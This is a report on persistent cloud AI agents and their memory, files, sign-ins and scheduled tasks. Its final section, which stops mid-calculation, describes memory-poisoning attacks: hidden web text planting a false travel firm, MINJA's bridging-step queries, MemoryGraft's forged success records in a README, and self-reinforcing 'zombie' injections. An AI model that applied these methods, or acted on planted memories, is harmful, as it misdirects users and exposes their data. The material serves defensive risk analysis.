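# Persistent memory and cloud computers for AI agents: risks to data, permissions and oversight, and release across regions

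## What a persistent AI agent is

A persistent AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, keeps files and information from one conversation to the next, and can continue working while the user is away. Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced one in 2026. These agents read email, fill in web forms, run programs and prepare documents. They work on a computer in a data centre, so the user's laptop doesn't need to be open. Most of them also use stored information about the user.

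Engineers use *state* to mean everything that remains after a conversation ends: memory, files, sign-ins, settings and scheduled tasks. A persistent agent has much more state than an ordinary chatbot, which has little, and this difference accounts for most of what is new about its risks.

### Terms

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. If a user asks about trains to Leeds on Friday, a chatbot explains how to find one, while an agent opens the rail company's website and fills in the form. A *session* is one continuous stretch of work or conversation between a user and an assistant, such as the ten minutes between asking for the train and closing the app.

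The model inside the agent works only from the text that the surrounding software gives it at each step. The *context window* is the limit on the amount of that text. In a conversation that runs for days, a departure time mentioned on the first morning may no longer fit, and the model then cannot use it. *Memory* keeps information available beyond this limit and after the session ends by storing text or records elsewhere and putting them back into the model's input later. If a note that the user prefers an aisle seat is saved in March, the software can look it up and add it to the input when the same person books in May. The model need not have learned anything in between.

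A *virtual machine* is a computer made of software. It has its own operating system, files and browser, but it runs on a larger physical computer, so one server can hold dozens of virtual machines for different customers. In this report, a *cloud computer* is a virtual machine on the provider's servers where the agent works. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. For example, a program in a sandbox without network access can reformat a spreadsheet but cannot send it to anyone. A *connected app* is an outside service that the user has allowed the agent to read or change, such as a Gmail account that the agent may search for booking confirmations.

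*Prompt injection* is text that somebody places in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the standard example, in which a command hidden in a web page's invisible elements tricks the agent into sending the attacker private data from a connected app.

### Remembering, keeping a machine, working unattended

Remembering a user, having a persistent computer and working unattended are separately engineered features of an AI agent, and a product can have one without the others. Advertisements for "always-on" agents tend to present them as one feature.

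ChatGPT can have memory in ordinary conversations without a dedicated computer or an agent running programs. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the feature can use, depending on the user's plan and region. In *Dreaming*, its announcement of a newer version of the system, OpenAI says the aim is for conversations to start from shared context.

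The ChatGPT agent of July 2025 came close to the reverse case. It had a virtual computer, but OpenAI launched it with memory switched off. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists that decision among the product's safety measures. However, cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser, persisted under each site's own rules until the user deleted them. OpenAI presented this as a way to make repeat visits more efficient, but it meant the agent could still be signed in to the user's accounts with memory off.

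An agent can work unattended without a long memory or a single lasting machine. In Codex Cloud, OpenAI's programming service, tasks continue while the user's computer is asleep, and each task gets its own isolated workspace, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A reusable environment with the project's code and tools carries over between tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share inside an organisation, also run in the cloud while people are away, and that users can schedule them.

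A common explanation for the design of the new products, given by Shivam (2026) in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, is that a chatbot needs little more than a model and a conversation, whereas an agent that works continuously needs somewhere to run software, store files and maintain its state between sessions. Such an agent does need somewhere to run software, but Codex Cloud suggests that it does not always need the same environment each time, at least for work such as programming, where the project's files are already organised in a repository elsewhere. A persistent machine is more useful for messier work that involves half-finished documents, installed programs and websites that require a new sign-in at every visit. Providers can choose how much to keep for each kind of work.

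### From Operator to dots

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that could scroll, click and type on web pages. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* notes that it could not use programs outside the browser, such as spreadsheet or slide software. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator and deep research, a tool that gathers and summarises material from many websites, into ChatGPT agent. The new agent had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal (a window for typed commands) on a single virtual computer. It could download a file from a website, alter it with a command and view the result in the browser, keeping the context of the task from one step to the next.

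Users could schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday, but otherwise the agent waited for them. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of the OpenAI team said that every task began with a request from the user, and that in future the agent should do things "without you having to even ask". She also said memory and personalisation were important for agents. By then, OpenAI already wanted most of the features it sold as new in the autumn of 2026.

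The push for persistent agents came partly from outside the large companies. OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers, appeared in November 2025, and The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's answer to Claude Cowork* traces the breakthrough of workplace agents to it. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* attributes much of OpenClaw's appeal to the computer it ran on. A user could leave it running on an always-on laptop or a rented server, where it could create folders, install software and maintain databases, then use them again in later conversations. Its state was spread across the whole computer rather than kept only in a chat history or memory file. That made OpenClaw useful, but it also left the owner to secure whatever accumulated there. The commercial agents of 2026 offer something similar on the provider's servers, where the provider handles most of the security and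 also holds the data.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs former users to ChatGPT Work.

### The current products

Google was the first of the five companies to announce an agent of this kind. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), published for I/O, its annual developer conference, introduced Gemini Spark as a personal agent that proactively manages tasks under the user's direction. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reported that Spark runs on dedicated virtual machines and takes assignments through its own Gmail address.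 A typical job is to pull information out of Gmail, arrange it in a Google Sheet and keep the sheet up to date under a standing instruction. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked. This shows that it works unattended, but not whether it keeps the same machine and files from one day to the next.

SpaceXAI followed on 11 August with Grok Bot, which it developed with the coding company Cursor. The user creates several agents, called Bots, gives each a role and lets them hand work to one another. The Bots sign in to the tools the user already has, including websites that offer no technical interface for other software. The Indian Express reports that each Bot has its own computing environment, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) states that the Bots share one computer in the cloud. The maker's account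 is the better evidence. The difference matters because programs on a shared machine can often reach each other's files unless someone has restricted access.

Meta announced Muse on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an interface that looks like a text thread, where users can name their agent and give it an avatar. The agent and the user's data are housed in a dedicated virtual machine, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls a Secure VM. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. It also makes unprompted suggestions, drawing on details that the user may have mentioned only once. In Meta's example, it remembers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before it sends dinner invitations, so its memory for one user soon holds facts about several other people.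 Muse's model is called Muse Spark and is unrelated to Google's Gemini Spark. Shivam reports that Meta has also tested a system in which human contractors take over telephone calls that the agent cannot complete.

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT. The user gives it a goal, connects it to a set of apps and limits what it may do alone. It runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to watch the work, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's plugins can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, and with permission it can also work on the user's laptop. Users can reach their dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and it keeps the context when they switch between them. Since 28 October, some users in the United States have also been able to exchange text messages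 with their dot, which may text first.

When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this time, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a record. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, drafted the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans and has since widened access, reaching ChatGPT Plus subscribers in Britain in December, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026).

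Anthropic came last, on 21 October, with a research preview of Claude Duet for subscribers on a US waiting list. Duet runs on its own virtual machine and checks the user's connected accounts every few hours. Anthropic explained that constant checking would use up the plan's allowance much faster, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Each morning Duet goes through the user's email and calendar, ranks what needs attention and can draft replies for review. Users can open separate channels for separate topics, but all the channels share one memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Anthropic told the press that Duet starts with the memory, skills and connected apps from the user's existing Claude account. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported this as a convenience during setup.

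The table sets the five side by side. "Unknown" marks a point on which no clear statement from the maker supports an answer.

| Agent | Where the machine runs | Does it outlast the session? | Is memory on by default? | Does it act unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud | Works on with the laptop closed; whether files stay is unknown | Unknown | Yes, manages tasks proactively |
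| Grok Bot | In the cloud, one computer for all of a user's Bots | Yes, works around the clock | Remembers conversations; default setting unknown | Unknown |
| Muse | Meta's cloud, one machine per person | Yes, holds the agent and the user's data | Remembers the user; default setting unknown | Yes, makes suggestions |
| Dots | In the cloud, one computer per dot | Yes, always on | Has memory; default setting unknown | Yes, with read-only access to apps |
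| Claude Duet | In the cloud, its own machine | Works on after the app closes; whether files stay is unknown | Carries over from the Claude account | Yes, daily briefing and regular checks |

The memory column is the least satisfactory. Makers advertise memory as a feature of most of these agents, but that doesn't establish whether it is on by default. The last column covers acting unprompted, which is different from acting without approval. The dot that found the missing invoice acted unprompted but did not go further without approval. Spark, Muse and Duet also ask before they send an email or spend money, according to their makers, so in principle much of what these agents do on their own initiative is reading and drafting.

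The invoice is also an example of how kept state can be useful. The dot was running when its owner had asked it for nothing, and it had access to enough of his affairs to see that something was missing. An agent that starts clean and waits for a request would not have helped. But a clean start also removes risks automatically. When the provider wipes the machine, it deletes the files, the browser's open sign-ins and any hostile instruction that the agent saved there from a web page. On a machine that persists, all of these remain until somebody removes them, and the agent may next come across them while the user is asleep. What changes when an agent keeps its state, and how far do the providers' safeguards make up for the loss of this automatic cleanup?

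## What the agent keeps between sessions

Suppose a user in Leeds gives an agent three weeks to find her a flat. She has a cat and wants two bedrooms for no more than £1,100 a month. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* suggests an instruction much like this for a dot: search every weekday, report only flats that allow cats and have a washing machine, and ask before contacting anyone. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists watching for apartments among a dot's everyday uses. The user connects her email and calendar so that the agent can fit viewings around her work, and approves a sign-in to a lettings website.

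After an hour of this, the agent has state stored in several places. The user wrote some of it, the model wrote some, and the rest came from the lettings website and the email provider. Each part comes back into use differently, and the user can inspect some parts much more easily than others.

### The layers of state

Memory consists of short texts about the user, such as "has one cat" or "works from home on Fridays". The model writes most of them, sometimes at the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, so it may begin the flat search with something the user mentioned months ago while planning a holiday.

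Ordinary ChatGPT has a summary page where users can view and correct the highlights of what the system has stored about them. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that a dot and ChatGPT share memories, but that users cannot currently view, delete or directly change individual dot memories. Turning off Memory in ChatGPT stops the sharing, but the dot keeps the memories it already has.

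Chat history is the full record of what the user and the agent wrote to each other, and the user can scroll back through it. After a few weeks, it is usually too long for the model to read in full, so the software searches it for relevant passages or condenses it into memories. When the exact wording matters, the history is better evidence than a memory because it still shows who wrote what.

The agent also writes files to its disk, such as a spreadsheet of flats, photographs and floor plans. OpenAI says it gave developers a computer environment for their agents partly to solve practical problems, such as where to put intermediate files and how to avoid pasting large tables into a prompt. A spreadsheet of a hundred flats takes up almost no disk space, but it would fill a good part of the context window if the software pasted in every row. If the spreadsheet stays on disk, the model can look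 up just the three rows it needs. An owner who watches a dot's screen for a few minutes won't see everything on its disk.

Unlike the layers above, installed software and settings can affect the agent without the model reading them. Suppose the agent writes a script that collects new flat listings each morning and discards those above £1,100. The script runs the next day whether or not the model reads it again. If it also discards ground-floor flats by mistake, those listings never reach the model, and nothing in its input indicates an error. The user receives only the finished list and is even less likely to notice the mistake.

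When the user approves a login, the website places a cookie in the agent's browser, which sends it back on every later visit. The dot then stays signed in until the site's session expires, without the user having to approve the login again. The model doesn't need to see the cookie or the password. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says it doesn't show the model passwords stored in the password manager 1Password. The user can see and clear the cookies, for one site or for all, in the cloud browser's settings.

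Connected apps use a separate form of access. The user grants it in a menu, and the outside service then accepts a stored credential from the agent in place of her password. According to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*, the user opens the dot's profile, chooses Customize and then Plugins, selects an app and reviews its permissions. She can disconnect the app in the same menu. Clearing all the browser's cookies probably won't stop the agent from reading her email, since the email connection doesn't depend on the browser.

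Scheduled tasks are the only layer that starts the agent. The user creates most tasks by giving instructions, and the dot's activity view shows her what is in progress and what the dot is watching in the background, and lets her delete tasks. An agent can also create tasks for itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises a report by Wired that OpenAI was testing a mode for Codex that would create its own follow-up tasks across sessions until the user put it to sleep. With such a mode, the user can no longer predict what the agent will do from her own instructions, so she needs a complete and readable list of tasks.

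### How a memory forms

OpenAI's Computer History, introduced in August 2026, is an optional feature of the ChatGPT desktop app for Macs that stores memories of what the user does on her own computer. It isn't part of dots, but it is a good example of how software turns an event into a memory, because press accounts cover almost every step.

OpenAI's Computer History records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between programs through the Mac's accessibility system, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature*. It leaves out private browsing windows and any apps or websites the user has excluded. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches Computer History To Track App And Browsing Activities* (2026), the Mac keeps the raw record for up to 48 hours and sends it to OpenAI's servers, which turn it into text memories and then delete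 their copy of the record. The memories go back to the Mac as text files, and a timeline lists them by day and time, each with a title, a summary and the apps involved. ChatGPT can draw on these entries when the user later asks for help. In OpenAI's demonstration, an employee had ChatGPT find the last document he had edited and check whether he had shared it with colleagues.

In the flat search, the agent observes adverts, emails and the user's replies, but the steps are similar, and errors can occur at each one.

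#### Choosing what to keep

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory system in April 2024. It saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, so it missed much of what users said in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many past conversations and builds memories from them without the user asking. According to Digital Applied (2026), a new version that began reaching American subscribers on 4 June 2026 no longer depends on the old list of saved memories.

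Dreaming should help the agent forget less, but it can also turn a passing remark into a rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a personalised Singapore itinerary ranks the city's hawker centres, its open-air food halls, last among five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. That may be what this user wants. But if he had only complained once about a single restaurant, the same note would steer him away from some of the best-known food in the city, and he might never learn why. If the user in Leeds rejects one flat because lorries pass the window, the agent could store "dislikes main roads" or only "rejected this flat because of lorries". The broader note is more useful when it is correct, but an error in it does more damage.

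An agent with one job can use a narrower filter. Microsoft Azure's *Memory & Knowledge*, the documentation for an agent that helps engineers run online services, lists what the agent records: limits on a problem, fixes that worked or failed, dependencies that are easy to miss, and configuration details. A comparable list is hard to write for an assistant that handles unrelated tasks, such as looking for flats and drafting invoices.

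#### Losing the source

The source of a statement is one of the first details lost in a summary. Suppose an advert on day 3 says "pets considered", and the agent notes that the flat may accept cats. On day 6 the software merges this with other notes, and the result reads "Headingley flat accepts cats". That sentence doesn't show whether the landlord confirmed it, the user said it or the model inferred it from the advert. A false statement planted on a web page would look the same after merging.

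Keeping the source with each memory would help. A Computer History entry lists the apps that contributed to it, but the name of an email program doesn't identify the email. Once the raw record is gone, nobody can check the summary against it.

#### Facts that go out of date

A memory that was correct when the software saved it can later become wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight and gets suggestions for Singapore, because the system's memory doesn't reflect that his trip there has ended. Dreaming addresses this by revising memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

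Recording a planned trip as a past one once its date has passed works if the trip took place. If the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the revision would turn an outdated plan into a false statement about the past, which is harder to recognise as doubtful. Flats carry the same risk, since an advert can disappear because somebody rented the flat or because the landlord moved it to another website, and the date alone doesn't show which happened.

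#### Bringing it back

The software cannot give the model everything it has stored, so the software has to choose again, this time what to load. Microsoft's agent always loads one overview file of about 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words), which links to longer files on particular subjects. OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar arrangement. The software puts a summary into the model's input, and the agent can search the memory files when the summary is not enough. This keeps the input short, but the model has to recognise when it needs information that isn't there. If the note about the cat is in a longer file and the overview doesn't mention pets, the agent may shortlist a flat that bans them.

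Orgo, a company that sells cloud computers for agents, describes memory as a loop. Before each task, the software searches for relevant memories and adds them to the prompt. After the agent does the work, the software stores the new interaction. Storing it can reinforce an error. If the agent recommends a flat because of a wrong note about cats, the recommendation enters the record, and later summaries can draw on both the note and the recommendation.

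OpenAI reports that in its own tests, its newest system does better than the two before it at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. In the recall test, as OpenAI describes it, the model gets a question that requires a fact about the user and scores if it uses the right context. Such a test is good at finding forgotten facts but much less likely to find a false memory that isn't relevant to any of the questions. False memories are the more serious problem for an agent that acts on its notes while the user is asleep.

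### The flat search on days 1, 7 and 21

The table shows what the agent in Leeds might have accumulated by the end of three different days. The entries are invented, but each belongs to a layer described above.

| Layer | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Two bedrooms, £1,100, one cat; older facts from ChatGPT | Also "dislikes main roads" and "Headingley flat accepts cats" | Budget now £1,200; "prefers quiet top-floor flats" |
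| Chat history | The request and a few answers | A week of alerts and replies | Three weeks of both, with her reasons for rejecting each flat |
| Files | An empty spreadsheet | 40 listings with photographs and floor plans | 130 listings, most no longer available; a rental application with her payslips |
| Software and settings | The browser | A script that discards flats above £1,100 | The same script, unchanged |
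| Sign-ins | One lettings site | Three lettings sites | Two still valid, one expired |
| Connected apps | Email and calendar | Email and calendar | Email, calendar and Google Drive |
| Scheduled tasks | Search every weekday | The search and reminders for two viewings | The search and a follow-up to a landlord |

On day 15 the user told the agent she could pay £1,200. The agent updated its memory, and if she asks about her budget it gives the right answer. But the script from the first week still discards everything above £1,100, so she receives no flats between £1,100 and £1,200. Correcting one layer doesn't correct the others, so an agent may state a new instruction accurately while still running software based on the old one. She could catch this by asking the agent to check its script, if she knew the script existed.

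A similar problem arises when the search ends. On day 22 she signs a lease and deletes the task in the activity view, which stops the daily search. Deleting the task doesn't remove the payslips, the two valid sign-ins, the email connection or the note about quiet top-floor flats, because they belong to other layers. OpenAI puts the controls for cookies, apps and tasks in separate menus. She may have told the agent in a chat message that the search is over, but it may not treat that as a reason to clean up.

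### Four places to keep the state

How much of this exists on day 22 depends on the design of the product.

The cleanest design gives each session a new sandbox. Anthropic adopted it for the cloud version of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in October 2026. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation of the change by Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic. The older version ran a virtual machine on the user's own computer, with access only to data the user had added to the session. Users disliked its effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and the work stopped when they closed the laptop. In the new version, the virtual machine runs in the cloud, and the sandboxes for different sessions share no state. When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it.

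In this design, the flat-hunting script from the first week would be lost, along with its mistake, unless somebody saved it elsewhere. The user would also have to save the spreadsheet on her laptop or in a connected app. Anthropic has removed the layers of state on the machine but kept those attached to the account and the browser. Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that conversations, skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) and connected apps carry over between Cowork in the Chrome browser and Claude's other apps. In Chrome, Claude also uses the logins that the user's browser already has.

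A second design keeps the disk and discards the computer. The files stay in storage, and the provider attaches a temporary machine to them whenever there is work to do. In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Bhardwaj (2026), who builds infrastructure at OpenAI, argued that persistent disks and efficient snapshots make long-running agent work reliable. A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine at one moment, from which the provider can start it again. If a faulty program ruins the spreadsheet on day 12, the provider can go back to day 11. Snapshots can also undo an infection if someone knows when it began. An ordinary restart is less helpful against an infection because it ends any running program but leaves bad files on the disk for the next machine.

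Muse and dots give each user or agent a dedicated cloud computer. Of the cloud designs, this one keeps the most state, and the case for it is strong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes that a dot's computer is separate from the user's device unless she connects the two. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* similarly says that giving a dot a job doesn't give it access to everything on the laptop. If a fake lettings site tricks the agent into opening a malicious file, the damage starts on a machine that holds floor plans and a spreadsheet, not the user's tax returns and family photographs.

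Security updates are also easier to deliver in the cloud. When someone finds a flaw in a browser, the provider can update every cloud computer it runs, perhaps within hours. On private computers, the update depends on each owner, who may not know it exists. A cloud agent can also keep working while the user's laptop is closed. This could decide the outcome of a flat search, because a good flat at a fair rent may be gone by the time the user gets home from work.

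However, this separation does not protect data the dot can reach through connections the user has opened. According to The Indian Express, agents of this kind work best when users give them broad access to their data, apps and accounts. If the accountant emailed the tax returns and the dot can search that mailbox, it can reach them even if they are not on its computer.

OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps its state on a computer the user controls. ValetVet's *Teaching Your AI to Remember*, a guide for its users, has the agent write one file about the owner's live systems and another for important decisions, both as plain text in an ordinary folder. The owner can open the files, correct a line, copy them to a new computer or delete them. OpenClaw is clearly better than dots on this point, because dots users cannot view or edit individual memories.

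Plain files are also easy for others to read. The guide suggests recording the address of the owner's server and how to connect to it, and storing the keys separately. This is sensible, but any program that can read the folder can also find the server's address. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) raised a similar objection to Computer History, which stores its memory files on the Mac without encryption. MacStories also saw a resemblance to OpenClaw, and remarked that anyone familiar with it would know what direction the feature was taking.

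The main drawback of the dedicated cloud machine is that the provider holds the state. By day 21 one company has the user's payslips, her signed-in browser, a working connection to her email and a set of notes about how she wants to live. She depends on that company to show her what it holds and to delete it when she asks, and if she loses her account she may lose three weeks of work with it. Keeping files on the user's own computer reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. Computer History keeps its memory files on the user's Mac, but the raw record passes through OpenAI's servers first. Any agent that uses a model in the cloud has to send it some text at each step, but when the files are kept locally, the provider receives the passages the agent needs for a task and doesn't hold the whole disk.

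Businesses may get a middle option. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, whose software runs agents in environments the customer controls, it said agents would be able to work inside an organisation's own cloud while OpenAI supplied the model and the coordination. The organisation would have more control over its data and infrastructure. This suits a company with a cloud account and people to manage it. The user in Leeds has neither, so her practical choice is between a provider's servers and her own laptop.

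## How a hostile instruction can outlast the session

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from Forcepoint X-Labs, a security company's research group. An office assistant with a browser reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom names a firm called ABC Travel Support as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant's software extracts this text along with the rest, and the assistant saves the claim as a fact about how the organisation handles travel. A month later, an airline cancels the user's flight. He asks the assistant what to do, and it recommends ABC Travel Support. According to the article, researchers have already demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

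An ordinary prompt injection has to work while the hostile text is in the model's input. In the travel example, the attacker only needs the assistant to save one sentence, which can affect its answer when the user later asks a relevant question. Researchers call this *memory poisoning*, which means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. When the bad advice appears, the user has little reason to connect it with a page the assistant read a month earlier.

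### From a web page to the agent's own notes

The attack succeeds only if the agent reads the hostile text, stores it or something derived from it, retrieves that memory in a later session and acts on it.

Providers can do little to keep an agent from reading hostile instructions. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI says an agent may encounter them in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, CyberScoop reported.

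Hostile text is harder to recognise once it is stored, because a stored note can lose the record of where it came from. Developers train models to be wary of instructions in web pages, but the model now reads the sentence about ABC Travel Support from memory. This may be one reason *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

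*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process formally. Let *M*ₜ be the state of the memory after session *t*, with *M*₀ empty. Before each session, a retrieval function ρ takes the memory left by the previous session and the user's new request *x*ₜ, and returns the stored text that the model will see:

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Hostile text enters a session as something the agent observes, such as the content of a web page. It becomes part of that session's record, so the software can write it into memory and retrieve it in any later session. The benchmark scores a session 1 if the agent's actions and final response carry out the attacker's objective, and 0 if they don't. Poisoning has worked when a session scores 1 even though no new hostile text entered during it.

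If the provider empties the memory after every session, ρ has nothing to return. The attack is also limited because what ρ returns depends on the new request. A false claim about a travel firm, for example, may have no effect during weeks of work on spreadsheets. An attacker therefore wants to plant something that resembles many future requests.

### Files, settings and scheduled tasks

Hostile content can also stay in the other layers of an agent's state. In the Leeds flat search, the agent might copy each flat's description into its spreadsheet, including one that contains an instruction meant for AI agents. When it opened the spreadsheet the next morning to compare prices, it would read the instruction again, now in a file it made itself. A rule to distrust web pages wouldn't apply to that file, and deleting the agent's memories wouldn't remove the instruction, because the text is on the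 disk.

Settings and installed software can keep an attack going without the model rereading the hostile instruction. If the agent follows a hostile page's instruction to add a fake lettings site to the list that its script searches, the script will fetch adverts from that site every weekday, even after the original instruction is gone.

With a scheduled task, the attacker can also influence when the agent runs. A task to check a certain page at three in the morning starts the agent while the user is asleep, with her email and calendar connected. The task can also undo a cleanup. If she deletes a false memory on Tuesday but leaves the task in place, the agent reads the page again on Wednesday and may save the same claim. Files can also bring the claim back, since the software may draw on them when it next writes a summary. She would have to clean the memory, tasks and files at the same time.

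### What the experiments found

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the problem in ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave it memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, explored connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing as ways for an outsider to write to a user's memory. In a later demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a visit to one website planted a memory that made ChatGPT stop working in later sessions until the user found and deleted it. OpenAI called this a "model safety issue", not a security issue. In September 2024 it blocked a route through which planted memories had been sending users' conversations to an attacker, but hostile pages could still plant memories.

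Early academic work assumed that an attacker could write directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base, as in AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024. Outsiders rarely have that access, but *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires only asking the agent ordinary questions.

MINJA works on agents that save past questions and their own reasoning as examples for later use. The attacker asks a question and adds text that leads the agent to write "bridging steps", a line of reasoning that connects a subject another user will probably ask about to the result the attacker wants. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the memory holds what looks like a normal question followed by the agent's own reasoning. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record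 as an example.

According to TechRadar, the tests covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. More than 95% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and the attack as a whole succeeded more than 70% of the time. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper on agents for health records, which noted that MINJA achieved these rates under idealised conditions. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

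MINJA also requires a memory that several people share. A dot works for one owner, so a stranger cannot simply type questions into it. The attack is more relevant to agents that a whole team uses with a shared memory. The remedies proposed in the MINJA paper include memory isolation and strong user authentication. Keeping each person's records apart would remove most of this risk.

Personal agents are more exposed to attacks that arrive in something the agent reads. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker puts invented records of successful tasks, along with code, in a file such as a README, the introductory document of a software project. Anyone who publishes a project can do this. The agent reads the file and saves the records as its own experience. When it later gets a similar job, the software compares that job with the stored records, partly by shared words and partly by cosine similarity,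 a measure of how closely the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction. It retrieves the false records, and the agent copies their unsafe procedure. This continues until somebody purges the memory.

A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model could miss such a record, because the record only describes how an earlier task succeeded. The attack exploits agents' tendency to repeat what worked last time. This usually improves their results, but the software has no independent evidence of what worked.

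A single note planted in an agent's memory may never resurface, because memory systems drop old text when space runs out or retrieve only what seems relevant. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes how attackers can get around this with a self-reinforcing injection, which keeps itself in the memory while the agent goes on doing normal work for its user. The name refers to botnets, which are networks of computers hijacked without their owners noticing.

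*Zombie Agents* probably overstates the danger for real products. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that the attack on retrieval-based memory works only if the agent stores the same hostile text hundreds of times. Software that removes duplicates would stop the attack, but simple deduplication removes only identical copies and might miss a false claim that the agent has reworded.

Another possible barrier is that modern memory software saves only what seems worth keeping. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get through this selection while remaining inconspicuous and easy to retrieve, and tests it on several kinds of agent and memory, including a real-world agent system. The selection is meant to find information that will be useful later, not to act as a security check, and a claim about the official travel provider would be very useful if it were true.

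In the experiment closest to current products, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (*Hidden in Memory*, 2026) hid text in outside material, such as a document, web page or code repository, to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. Assistants using GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of cases, and those using Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Once retrieved, the memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

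The second range leaves out every conversation in which the software didn't retrieve the false memory. If, for illustration, the software retrieves it in one conversation out of ten, with storage at 99.8% and the agent acting on the retrieved memory 60% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about 6% of conversations. Because the memory persists, the attacker gets many chances, and the chance of at least one success over twenty conversations is about 71%, if each is independent. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs dots, so the rates for dots may be different.

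*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that aggressive saving and retrieval, which help an agent with long tasks, also give attackers more opportunities. A provider could lower the risk by making its agents save and retrieve less, but they would then do less well on long tasks.

### Ninety days of exposure

A small calculation shows why it matters so much how long an infection lasts. All the inputs are invented. An agent meets 10 hostile items a day for 90 days, and each has a 0.1% chance of planting something in its state. The chance that at least one of the 900 succeeds is

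1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

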